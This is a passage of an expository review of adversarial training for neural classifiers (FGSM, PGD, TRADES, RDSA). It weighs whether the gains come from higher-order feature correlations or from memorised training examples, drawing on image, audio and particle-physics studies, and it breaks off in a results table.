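# Whether adversarial training helps through higher-order input correlations or through memorised training examples

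## Adversarial training and the two explanations of its benefit

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning classifier on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the classifier fail. Researchers first developed it for image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. They have since applied it to sound recordings, hospital records and particle collisions. It usually makes a classifier harder to fool. It sometimes also improves performance on ordinary inputs, and nobody has settled why. One explanation is that the training pushes the network to use statistical relations among many input features at once. A rival explanation is that the network memorises particular training examples and benefits from doing so.

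### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A neural classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, a list of numbers called features (such as pixel intensities, or the energies and angles of particles), and returns a probability for each possible class. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad that output is when the true label is $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in a wrong one. Standard training lowers the average loss over the unaltered training examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Clean accuracy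 is the share of unaltered test inputs that the trained classifier labels correctly.

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the classifier gets wrong even though the change $\delta$ is small. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Most image work uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. Under this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the classifier still gets right under a stated attack.

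Why tiny changes should be enough was a puzzle until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple argument. Take a unit that adds up $n$ features with weights of average size $m$. Shift each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. No single feature has moved far, but with thousands of features the total can be large. The same reasoning gives a cheap attack on a whole network, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient:

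$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network misclassified about 1% of clean test images and 89.4% of images altered by FGSM, which could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The min-max objective and one training step

If the worry is the worst input within the budget, then the natural thing to minimise is the loss on that worst input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as

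$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation produces the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network on it. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), still takes this as the common form and groups later methods by whether they change the attack, the labels, the loss or the network.

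Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is FGSM in many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Their main colour-image experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 levels. In each training step, the program draws a batch of labelled photographs and adds a random change within the budget to each one. Holding the weights fixed, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value more than 8 levels from the original. It does this seven times. Then it holds the altered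 photographs fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights using the original labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

The program then throws the altered photographs away. When the same photograph next comes up, the weights have changed and the search starts afresh from a new random point, so the network rarely if ever meets the same altered image twice. The photograph and its label do recur on every pass through the data, which leaves plenty of room for memorising. (If the search fails and the network still gets the altered image right, the image goes into the update anyway. Strictly it is not an adversarial example, though common usage counts it as one.)

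The weight update is not obviously valid, because the attack would change with the new weights. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, under which the loss gradient at a true worst-case input also gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smoothness that real networks lack, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the justification depends on experiments. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around an image reached very similar losses, and the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. The trained network classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after standard training.

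Most of the benefit here comes from searching for the worst-case change to each image. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size in place of FGSM changes. These networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. Adding noisy copies of the data does not produce this kind of robustness, so any explanation has to account for what the worst-case direction adds.

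### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces a second objective that is used throughout this literature. It is based on two ways a classifier can fail under attack. The classifier may already get the unaltered input wrong (natural error), or it may get it right while the input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, so that a permitted change carries it across (boundary error). Robust error is the sum of the two.

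They also show how far clean error and robust error can conflict. In their example, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$, and neighbouring stripes have opposite labels. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but an attacker can push every point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a lower robust error, because it is wrong half the time whether or not the inputs are attacked.

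Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term compares the label $y$ with the network's output on the unaltered input $x$, and the second compares that output with the output on the altered input $x'$. The min-max objective instead compares the output on $x'$ directly with the label. Later work, including *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021), usually writes the second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the second term doesn't involve the label, it can use unlabelled data. Raising its weight, $1/\lambda$, increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, Zhang and colleagues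 got 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy at $1/\lambda = 0.1$, and 81.72% clean and 50.64% robust at $1/\lambda = 5$. With a larger network and $1/\lambda = 6$, they got 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust. They reported 87.30% and 47.04% for the min-max network of Mądry and colleagues under the same kind of attack.

### Three benefits that papers run together

"Adversarial training helps" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

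Adversarial training is meant to raise robust accuracy, and the gain is large and easy to reproduce. But a robust accuracy figure can be interpreted only if the budget and attack are given. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a single network scores 92.08% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 80.44% at a budget of 2/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, about ten points more than under 20-step PGD with the same budget.

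Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In baseline runs on CIFAR-10 in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), clean accuracy fell from 88.31% at a training budget of 2/255 to 86.41% at 4/255, 80.59% at 8/255 and 60.15% at 16/255. But Goodfellow and colleagues cut the clean error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84% by averaging the loss on clean and FGSM images. On ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, Xie, Tan and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) that training on adversarial images alone lowered one network's accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%, while training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images raised a larger network's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The mixture worked because the network kept separate normalisation statistics (the means and variances it uses to rescale its internal signals) for the two kinds of image. *Adversarial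 Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a larger gain in audio, with a ranking score on unaltered recordings rising from 0.47 to 0.56.

Mixing clean and adversarial inputs also matters in physics. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) reports that a collision classifier did worse on ordinary events after training on adversarial events alone. In the same study, training on both kinds made the classifier more robust to adversarial events and largely restored its performance on ordinary ones, but did not raise that performance above its original level.

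Adversarial training can also improve accuracy when training data are scarce. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few examples, mostly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, where the clean-accuracy penalty shrank as the training set grew. The choice of norm does not obviously explain the difference, because Tsipras and colleagues saw similar curves for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. They suggest that tolerance to small pixel changes suits digits better than photographs. Nor does adversarial training reliably improve robust accuracy when data are scarce. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt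 robust accuracy*, studied "directed" attacks, which target the part of the input that carries the class, and found that on small subsets of CIFAR-10 adversarial training left robust accuracy below that of standard training.

Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) proposed the correlation explanation in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*. They introduced it with the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack (RDSA), which disrupts relations among features while leaving each feature's own distribution nearly unchanged. They write of robustness, but they measured how well classifiers ranked *unaltered* test inputs after the training data was reduced, and performance got worse on two of their six tasks. A gain with limited data also does not by itself show that breaking correlations causes the improvement, because *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports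 such a gain from a physics attack designed to keep both the single-feature distributions and the correlations within their uncertainties.

### The two explanations as claims

Pick one score $A$ (robust accuracy at a stated budget, clean accuracy, or clean accuracy after a cut in the training data) and define the gain as

$$G = A(\text{adversarial training}) - A(\text{standard training})$$

for the same architecture and the same original examples. Both explanations are then claims about why $G$ is positive, and either could be right for one score and wrong for another.

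According to the correlation explanation, adversarial training produces $G$ by making the network rely less on the values of single features and more on relations among several of them. These relations hold across the whole distribution from which training and test inputs come. Flek and colleagues give the example of a particle's mass and the momentum of its decay products, which are related by energy conservation in every collision, so removing any one collision from the training set leaves the relation present in the rest. The explanation is false if both networks rely on such relations equally, or if $G$ is undiminished on data that contain no such relations. In the strict form considered here, the relations are higher-order, meaning that they involve three or more features and do not show up in means or pairwise correlations. Flek and colleagues did not measure relations of this kind,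 since they tracked the effect of their attack with correlation matrices, which record only pairs.

The memorisation explanation attributes $G$ to individual training examples. On this account, the network fits the labels of some examples in a way that depends on their being in the training set, and memorising them helps it with similar test inputs. The explanation is false if removing the memorised examples and retraining both networks leaves $G$ as large as before or larger.

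Nothing stops both from being true. A network might handle common inputs through general relations and rare ones through stored examples, and a relation that holds among only a dozen training examples is hard to file under either heading. Both could also be false. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out adversarial training for logistic regression, a classifier that just adds up weighted features, with labels $y = \pm 1$. There the inner maximum has an exact solution, and the loss becomes

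$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\big)\Big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training against the attack amounts to a penalty on large weights that fades once the model is confident enough. Such a model has no way to represent an interaction among features. If it does better on test data because of the penalty, the improvement comes from restraint on the weights, and neither explanation is needed.

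Much of the evidence that people cite to argue that memorisation causes the gain from adversarial training supports only the claim that adversarial training makes networks memorise. Dong and colleagues showed that a network trained with TRADES can fit adversarial examples with completely random labels, which it can only do by memorising. They blame memorisation for robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy still climbs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that adversarially trained networks fit the hardest training examples only by memorising them, and that removing those examples makes the networks more robust.

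## What higher-order correlations are and whether networks use them

Adversarial training can make a network rely more on higher-order correlations only if the data contain them and networks can learn them. Experiments on images and synthetic data give good reason to believe that both conditions hold. But all of those experiments used standard training, so they cannot show that adversarial training increases this reliance.

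### Moments and cumulants

The marginal distribution of a feature is the distribution of its values, ignoring every other feature. For example, a histogram of one pixel's brightness across a dataset estimates that pixel's marginal. Marginals don't describe how features vary together, so we also need joint moments, which are averages of products of features, such as $\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]$ at second order and $\mathbb{E}[x_ix_jx_k]$ at third. The first-order moment $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ is the mean.

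Raw moments are awkward because the higher ones contain leftovers from the lower ones. If two unrelated features each have a mean of 5, the average of their product is 25, which looks like a relation and isn't one. The covariance removes the leftover:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$$

Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the familiar correlation coefficient. Cumulants carry the same kind of subtraction to every order. The third cumulant, in the form used by Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, is

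$$\kappa_{ijk}=\mathbb{E}[x_ix_jx_k]-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\mathbb{E}[x_jx_k]-\mathbb{E}[x_j]\mathbb{E}[x_ix_k]-\mathbb{E}[x_k]\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]+2\,\mathbb{E}[x_i]\mathbb{E}[x_j]\mathbb{E}[x_k]$$

The third-order cumulant of three features is zero whenever one of them is independent of the other two. If all three are the same feature, the cumulant measures how skewed that feature's marginal distribution is, not how different features are correlated. Higher-order correlations here are therefore cumulants of at least three different features.

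Formally, the cumulants are the coefficients in the power series of $K(\xi)=\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\sum_i\xi_ix_i)\big]$. For Gaussian data with means $\mu_i$ and covariances $C_{ij}$ this series is short:

$$K(\xi)=\sum_i\mu_i\xi_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,\xi_i\xi_j$$

Every cumulant of Gaussian data above the second order is zero, so two Gaussian classes with the same means and covariances are the same distribution, and no classifier can tell them apart. Refinetti and colleagues also cite a theorem that a distribution has either at most two orders of non-zero cumulants or infinitely many. An experimenter can therefore make data that match a dataset's means and covariances and have no higher cumulants, but cannot make data that also match its non-zero third-order cumulants and have none above them.

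### The parity example

A class can depend on a higher-order correlation alone. For example, let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips, also $\pm1$, and set $x_3=y\,x_1x_2$. Class $+1$ consists of the inputs $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, and class $-1$ consists of the other four sign combinations.

Within each class every feature is $+1$ half the time, so every mean is zero. The pairwise products average to zero as well. For example, $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_3]=y\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^2x_2]=y\,\mathbb{E}[x_2]=0$. But

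$$\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2x_3]=y\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^2x_2^2]=y$$

The lower moments in the formula for the third cumulant are all zero, so the cumulant also equals $y$. The correlation matrix is the identity matrix in both classes, but the product of the three features always gives the right label.

If an attack redraws $x_3$ from its marginal distribution, a fair coin flip, every mean and pairwise correlation stays the same, but the product now agrees with the label only half the time. Such an attack can destroy the one useful relation in the data without changing the correlation matrix, which is the quantity Flek and colleagues tracked.

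In this example, a rule that adds the three features and outputs $+1$ when the sum is negative classifies six of the eight inputs correctly without multiplying anything. So a classifier with a simple form may still use higher-order statistics. With only eight possible inputs, a network that has stored all of them also behaves exactly like one that has learned the product. Appending 50 irrelevant coin flips to each input could separate the two cases. There would then be about $9\times10^{15}$ possible inputs, and a list of stored examples would be no use because a test input would almost never repeat a training input.

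### Means first, then covariances, then higher cumulants

Refinetti and colleagues proposed that networks learn these statistics from lowest order to highest. Early in training, a network separates the classes by their means, then also by their covariances, and only later by higher cumulants. They call this the distributional simplicity bias.

They derived the order for a single artificial neuron, which adds up weighted features and passes the sum through an S-shaped function. Its task was to separate two classes of points, each filling a rectangle in the plane of the first two features. The remaining features were Gaussian noise. Expanding the S-shaped function in powers of the weighted sum and cutting the expansion off at successive orders gives a sequence of classifiers. At the lowest order, the weights line up with $m$, the difference between the two class means. At the next, they become

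$$w\propto C_{\mathrm{w}}^{-1}m$$

where $C_{\mathrm{w}}$ is the covariance within the classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that discounts directions in which both classes are widely spread. The following order contributes no new statistical information. After that the fourth cumulant enters and turns the boundary towards the perfect one. In simulation the full neuron went through the same stages. Its boundary was a straight line throughout, and only the direction of the line changed.

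Every training step in this simulation drew a fresh input, so the neuron had nothing to memorise. It learned from statistics beyond the covariance, but this gives only limited support to the correlation explanation. Only two of the features were non-Gaussian, and the fourth cumulants that helped the neuron involved at most two features, so it did not learn from a relation among three or more.

The algebra does not carry over even to networks with two layers. For those, Refinetti and colleagues used surrogate data, meaning synthetic training sets that match the real one in some statistics and not in others. They made or borrowed three for CIFAR-10:

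- a Gaussian set, with images drawn from ten Gaussians that had the true mean and covariance of each class and no higher cumulants;
- a set from ten image generators (generative adversarial networks), each fitted to one class, with roughly the right means and covariances and some higher-order structure;
- a set from a diffusion model, a stronger kind of generator, with labels from an existing classifier.

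They trained a ResNet18, a common image network, on each set and on the real photographs, always from the same initial weights. They tested it on real photographs throughout training. The network trained on Gaussian images did as well as the one trained on photographs for about the first 50 steps. The network trained on images from the adversarial generators matched it for about 1,000 steps, and the one trained on diffusion images for about 2,000.

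These numbers bear on memorisation too. With 128 images in each step, 50 steps cover 6,400 of the 50,000 training photographs, so the network has not yet met any photograph twice. By step 2,000 it has gone through the set about five times and could have begun to store some. Yet a network that had trained only on diffusion images was still just as accurate on real test photographs. Up to that point, then, the accuracy seems to come from the distribution and not from particular photographs. (If the diffusion model had itself copied training photographs, the inference would be weaker.)

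The order was the same in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. But not every architecture gained much from the higher orders. The two-layer network was more accurate on real photographs after training on Gaussian images than after training on images from the adversarial generators, apparently because exact means and covariances helped it more than imperfect higher cumulants did.

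Refinetti and colleagues tested whether the networks moved on to a finer set of Gaussians, several per class, rather than to higher cumulants. They merged CIFAR-10 into two broad classes and made two surrogate datasets, one from two Gaussians and one from ten. A LeNet, a small convolutional network, matched the network trained on real photographs for equally many steps whichever surrogate it was trained on. If the real network had been learning the finer grouping next, the network trained on the ten-Gaussian surrogate should have matched it for longer.

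It remains uncertain which higher cumulants matter. Equal accuracy does not prove that two networks use the same statistics. The third cumulants of the two generated sets almost certainly differ from each other and from the real ones, yet the accuracy curves stay together long after the Gaussian curve has fallen below them. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant affects the network at that stage, but they do not identify which part.

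Higher-order correlations together contribute a lot to test accuracy. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* that removing the higher cumulants from the CIFAR-10 training classes lowered the test accuracy of various deep networks by up to 65 percentage points.

### Giving one class the statistics of another

Matching accuracy curves are indirect evidence about what a network uses. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, turned the design round: they trained networks on real images and tested them on images with altered statistics. They start from a Taylor series of the loss around the mean input $\mu$. Averaged over the data, it reads

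$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)]=\sum_\alpha\frac{(\partial^\alpha L)(\mu)}{\alpha!}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^\alpha\big]$$

where $\alpha$ lists how often each feature appears in a product. The expected loss is thus a sum over the moments of the data, each multiplied by a derivative of the loss. The factorials make the high-order terms tiny at first, and training can later raise the derivatives that go with them. This makes the order of learning plausible without proving it.

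If a network uses only statistics up to some order $k$, then giving images of class A the low-order statistics of class B should make the network classify them as B, and removing all statistics above order $k$ should not reduce its accuracy. Belrose and colleagues tested both predictions.

For the first test they needed edits that change the statistics of a class while moving each image as little as possible. One edit replaces every pixel value with the value of the same rank in the target class's marginal distribution. It changes the marginals and leaves the correlations between pixels largely intact, so a photograph of a Pekinese with the marginals of the goldfish class is still plainly a dog, with slightly reddish fur. (RDSA, the attack that Flek and colleagues used, does roughly the opposite.) A second edit also changes the covariances:

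$$T(x)=A(x-\mu_A)+\mu_B,\qquad A=C_A^{-1/2}\big(C_A^{1/2}C_B\,C_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}C_A^{-1/2}$$

Here $\mu_A,C_A$ and $\mu_B,C_B$ are the means and covariances of classes A and B. Among all maps that give class A the mean and covariance of class B, this one has the smallest average squared change.

On CIFAR-10, a network that ignored the edit would almost never name the target class. Partway through training, every network tested named it much more often than the 10% expected from random guessing. After about 1,000 of its roughly 65,000 training steps, a ConvNeXt V2 named the target class for more than 40% of the images with edited means and covariances, but the effect then faded.

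The deletion test used images that had a class's low-order statistics and were otherwise as random as possible. The crudest version drew each pixel independently from its marginal distribution, which removes all correlation. Early in training, some networks on some datasets classified these images more accurately than real ones. Accuracy on images with the class's covariances peaked later and higher. By the end of training, accuracy on the synthetic images had fallen substantially, often below chance. But on MNIST, where digits generated from means and covariances alone are clearly legible, accuracy on those digits hardly declined.

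One would expect the late decline if the finished networks depend on higher-order correlations, but it isn't conclusive. An image made of structured noise differs from a photograph in many ways, and any of them could make a network fail. The successful edits early in training are better evidence, because the networks gave the specific wrong answer one would predict from the altered statistics.

Standard training already produces image classifiers that appear to rely heavily on higher-order correlations, yet tiny adversarial changes defeat these classifiers. Using such correlations therefore cannot be enough to make a network robust. If the correlation explanation is right about robust accuracy, adversarial training must change which correlations a network uses. Researchers study this possibility in work on robust and non-robust features.

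The order of learning itself has held up fairly well. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, describes the work on it as a promising foundation for a scientific theory. It points to language models, whose predictions first follow the frequencies of single words or word fragments, then of pairs, then of triples. It also raises another possible cause, that networks may prefer patterns that occur very often in the training data, and that these may happen to be low-order. The difference could matter in physics, where a conservation law that relates several features holds in every collision. If networks prefer frequent patterns, they might learn such a law early despite its high order.

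### How many examples such learning needs

Székely and colleagues asked how much data a network needs when the classes differ only in their higher cumulants. Their test case, the spiked cumulant model, has two classes of inputs with $d$ features. Inputs in the first class are pure Gaussian noise $z$. Inputs in the second are

$$x=S\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\beta}{d}}\;g\,u+z\Big)$$

where $u$ is a fixed hidden direction (a list of $d$ entries, each $\pm1$), $g$ is a fresh random sign for each input, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the signal. The matrix $S$ rescales the inputs along $u$ so that their covariance is the same as that of the noise. Both classes then have zero means and identical covariances. Along $u$ the second class has two humps where the first has a single bell curve. At $\beta=10$, the value used in the experiments with neural networks, the humps sit at about $\pm0.95$ and have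 a standard deviation of about 0.3. This is obvious to anyone who knows $u$. Without $u$ it is very hard to see, because the signal is spread over all the features and each individual fourth cumulant has a size of only about $1/d^2$.

With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is about enough to detect the difference, because one can try all $2^d$ possible directions. Algorithms whose running time grows only as a power of $d$ need on the order of $d^2$ examples, if the low-degree conjecture is true. The conjecture has held in many benchmark problems but has not been proved in general. With a thousand features, and ignoring constants, the requirement rises from thousands of examples to millions.

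Two-layer neural networks learned the task from a number of examples proportional to $d^2$, which is the best scaling the theory allows for any efficient method. Random-feature models, which fix their first layer at random values and train only the output, did no better than guessing with the same amount of data. When Székely and colleagues put the signal in the covariance instead, neural networks needed only about $d$ examples. The results on the first task are the cleanest evidence that networks can use higher-order correlations, because nothing else distinguishes its classes and the networks classified new inputs correctly.

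The amount of data needed to learn higher-order correlations is hard to reconcile with the claim that adversarial training helps through them. Flek and colleagues measured its benefit after cutting the training data, when these correlations should be hardest to learn. Refinetti and colleagues saw this difficulty with their single neuron, which learned no better from real data than from a Gaussian surrogate when it had few examples.

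But the $d^2$ figure does not apply in general. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features, so $d^2$ is about 9.4 million, yet networks evidently learn a great deal from higher cumulants with 50,000 photographs. In real images, the signal does not lie in a single direction that is undetectable from means and covariances. Many physics and tabular tasks also have far fewer features, which makes $d^2$ smaller. If adversarial training does help with scarce data through higher-order correlations, those correlations are probably easier to learn than the ones in the spiked cumulant model, or the altered inputs make them easier to find.

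### The argument from the structure of images

The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) make a much broader claim in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. They ask why image classifiers with more adjustable weights than training examples do well on new images. The guarantees of classical learning theory must hold for any data distribution, and they are too weak to be useful for networks this flexible. Batterman and Woodward answer that images have a particular statistical structure, and that networks generalise by finding correlations among many pixels at once.

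They draw an analogy with materials science. A solid built from alternating layers of a heat conductor and an insulator conducts heat well along the layers and poorly across them, so the proportions of the two materials do not determine how well it conducts. Predicting its behaviour also requires knowing how the parts are arranged, and for complicated arrangements this takes correlations among three, four or more points. They think "dog" and "cat" depend on the arrangement of pixels in the same way that a composite's conductivity depends on the arrangement of its grains.

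Batterman and Woodward's evidence is uneven, and much of it concerns power laws. In natural photographs, the strength of brightness variation falls off as a power of spatial frequency, and the covariance matrices of standard image datasets show a similar regularity. Both are second-order statistics. The power spectrum is a transform of the correlation between pairs of pixels, and Gaussian data with suitable covariances have the same power law, as Batterman and Woodward acknowledge when they compare the datasets with such data. The contrast with *uncorrelated* Gaussian data shows only that pixels are correlated, yet at one point they take it as a sign that classification needs statistics beyond the second order.

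A different observation in the same part of the paper supports their case better. In a set of woodland photographs, the distribution of contrast had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and it kept its shape when the researchers averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32. An average of 1,024 independent pixels would be close to Gaussian, and an average of jointly Gaussian pixels would be exactly Gaussian however strongly they were correlated. The heavy tails can therefore persist only if different pixels have nonzero joint cumulants above the second order. So natural images contain higher-order structure, but this observation doesn't show whether that structure helps to tell a dog from a cat.

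To show that it can separate classes, they use MNIST digits in pure black and white. For each digit, they plot the probability that two pixels a given distance apart are both white, and the probability that three pixels in a given arrangement are all white. They judge by eye that the three-pixel plots distinguish the digits distinctly better, but they report no classification accuracy for either measure. The three-pixel probabilities are also raw moments rather than cumulants, so they still include the contributions of means and pairs, which could account for some or all of the extra contrast. MNIST is also a poor test because Belrose and colleagues could generate legible digits from means and covariances alone.

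Batterman and Woodward support the claim that networks find such correlations mainly with the single neuron and the CIFAR-10 surrogates of Refinetti and colleagues, and they call the surrogate results somewhat preliminary. They also cite a study in which networks' weight matrices developed strong internal correlations during training, but that result doesn't link the correlations in the weights to input statistics of any particular order. Their paper is best read as a reasonable interpretation of the surrogate experiments that adds little independent support for the claim.

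If networks succeed on images because neighbouring pixels are similar and the same patterns recur at every scale, as Batterman and Woodward argue, they should do worse on data without those properties. Batterman and Woodward cite tabular data as an example, since it lacks both properties and methods based on decision trees often outperform neural networks on it. Flek and colleagues proposed the correlation explanation for inputs much closer to tables than to photographs, so we can't assume that evidence of image classifiers using higher-order correlations applies to their tasks.

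## An attack that breaks correlations and keeps each feature's distribution

Particle physicists trained classifiers on adversarial examples before anyone connected the practice with correlations. Their classifiers learn from simulated collisions and then sort real ones, so small simulation errors that change a classifier's answers are a problem. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use. Jet tagging means working out what kind of particle produced a jet (a narrow spray of other particles). Alexander Schmidt, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later worked on RDSA and on *MiniFool* (2025), an attack that keeps every change within the feature's experimental uncertainty.

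RDSA came from how physicists check their simulations. They mostly compare simulated and real data one feature at a time, so an attack that leaves each feature's histogram unchanged would pass the check. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, Saala combined this idea with the hypothesis that a network classifies more robustly if it focuses more on correlations. Saala explicitly assumed that a model learns more about higher-dimensional statistical moments when the single-feature distributions of its training set stay fixed.

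The later paper, by Flek and colleagues, makes a firmer claim. They write that training on RDSA examples "forces the network to focus on the differing correlations between classification classes", and they count their results as support for the hypothesis. They mention higher-order moments only as a subject for future research and never mention memorisation. Neither of the group's 2026 papers compares the two explanations or claims to rule memorisation out.

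### From histograms to altered inputs

RDSA needs a trained classifier and a dataset, and it works as follows.

1. It makes a finely binned histogram of every feature over the whole dataset, with all classes together.
2. For each input, it picks a set number of features at random, $n_{\text{vars}}$.
3. It replaces the value of each chosen feature with a random draw from that feature's histogram, independently of the other features.
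4. It asks the classifier for the class of the altered input. If the answer differs from the true label, it keeps the altered input as an adversarial example and stops.
5. Otherwise it redraws the same features and asks again. In the attack experiments it gave up after 100 attempts.

The method uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. It has no perturbation budget, so it can move a feature from one end of its range to the other.

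Flek and colleagues tracked four quantities. The fooling ratio is the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. The mean change is the average absolute difference between an original feature value and its replacement. The third quantity, the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares a feature's histogram before the attack, $p$, with its histogram afterwards, $q$:

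$$\mathrm{JSD}=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m)},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the distance is zero if the two histograms are identical. The fourth quantity is the average change in the correlation matrix $R$ of the $F$ features:

$$\langle c_c\rangle=\frac{1}{F^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|R^{\text{clean}}_{ij}-R^{\text{adv}}_{ij}\big|$$

RDSA gave a Jensen–Shannon distance of around 0.01 on the two physics tasks. The comparison attack, a gradient-based method for tabular data called LowProFool, typically gave distances two to ten times as large. RDSA changed the correlations a great deal, and removed them when it shuffled every feature. On all six tasks, the fooling ratio rose with the number of shuffled features.

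Because the histograms barely change, Flek and colleagues conclude that the attack fools classifiers by altering correlations. This doesn't follow, as a classifier with a single input feature shows, since it has no correlations between features to alter. Suppose the feature is usually positive in class A and usually negative in class B, and the two classes are equally large, with distributions that are mirror images around zero. RDSA redraws the value of a class A input until it is negative and the value of a class B input until it is positive. This fools the classifier every time, but the histogram of both classes combined stays the same.

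RDSA preserves the histogram of the pooled data, but here it has reversed the difference between the classes, which is what a classifier uses. It can therefore achieve a high fooling ratio, with the pooled histograms unchanged, even against a classifier that ignores correlations.

### Six tasks with reduced training sets

Flek and colleagues also used RDSA to enlarge small training sets. They cut each training set down, trained a network on the remaining examples, and ran RDSA on those examples. Then they added the adversarial examples, with their original labels, until the reduced set had doubled in size. They reset the network's weights, trained it again on the enlarged set, and tested it on the full, unaltered test set. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect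 ranking).

| Task | Input features (most that RDSA shuffled) | Adjustable weights | Training examples, full and reduced | AUROC after adding RDSA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible Higgs boson decays | 8 (8) | 210 | 200,000 → 1,000 | mostly lower |
| Rain in Australia the next day | 21 (9) | 1,421 | 93,094 → 1,396 | mostly lower |
| Jets from top quarks or W bosons | 87 (87) | 59,263 | 276,720 → 60,878 | higher |
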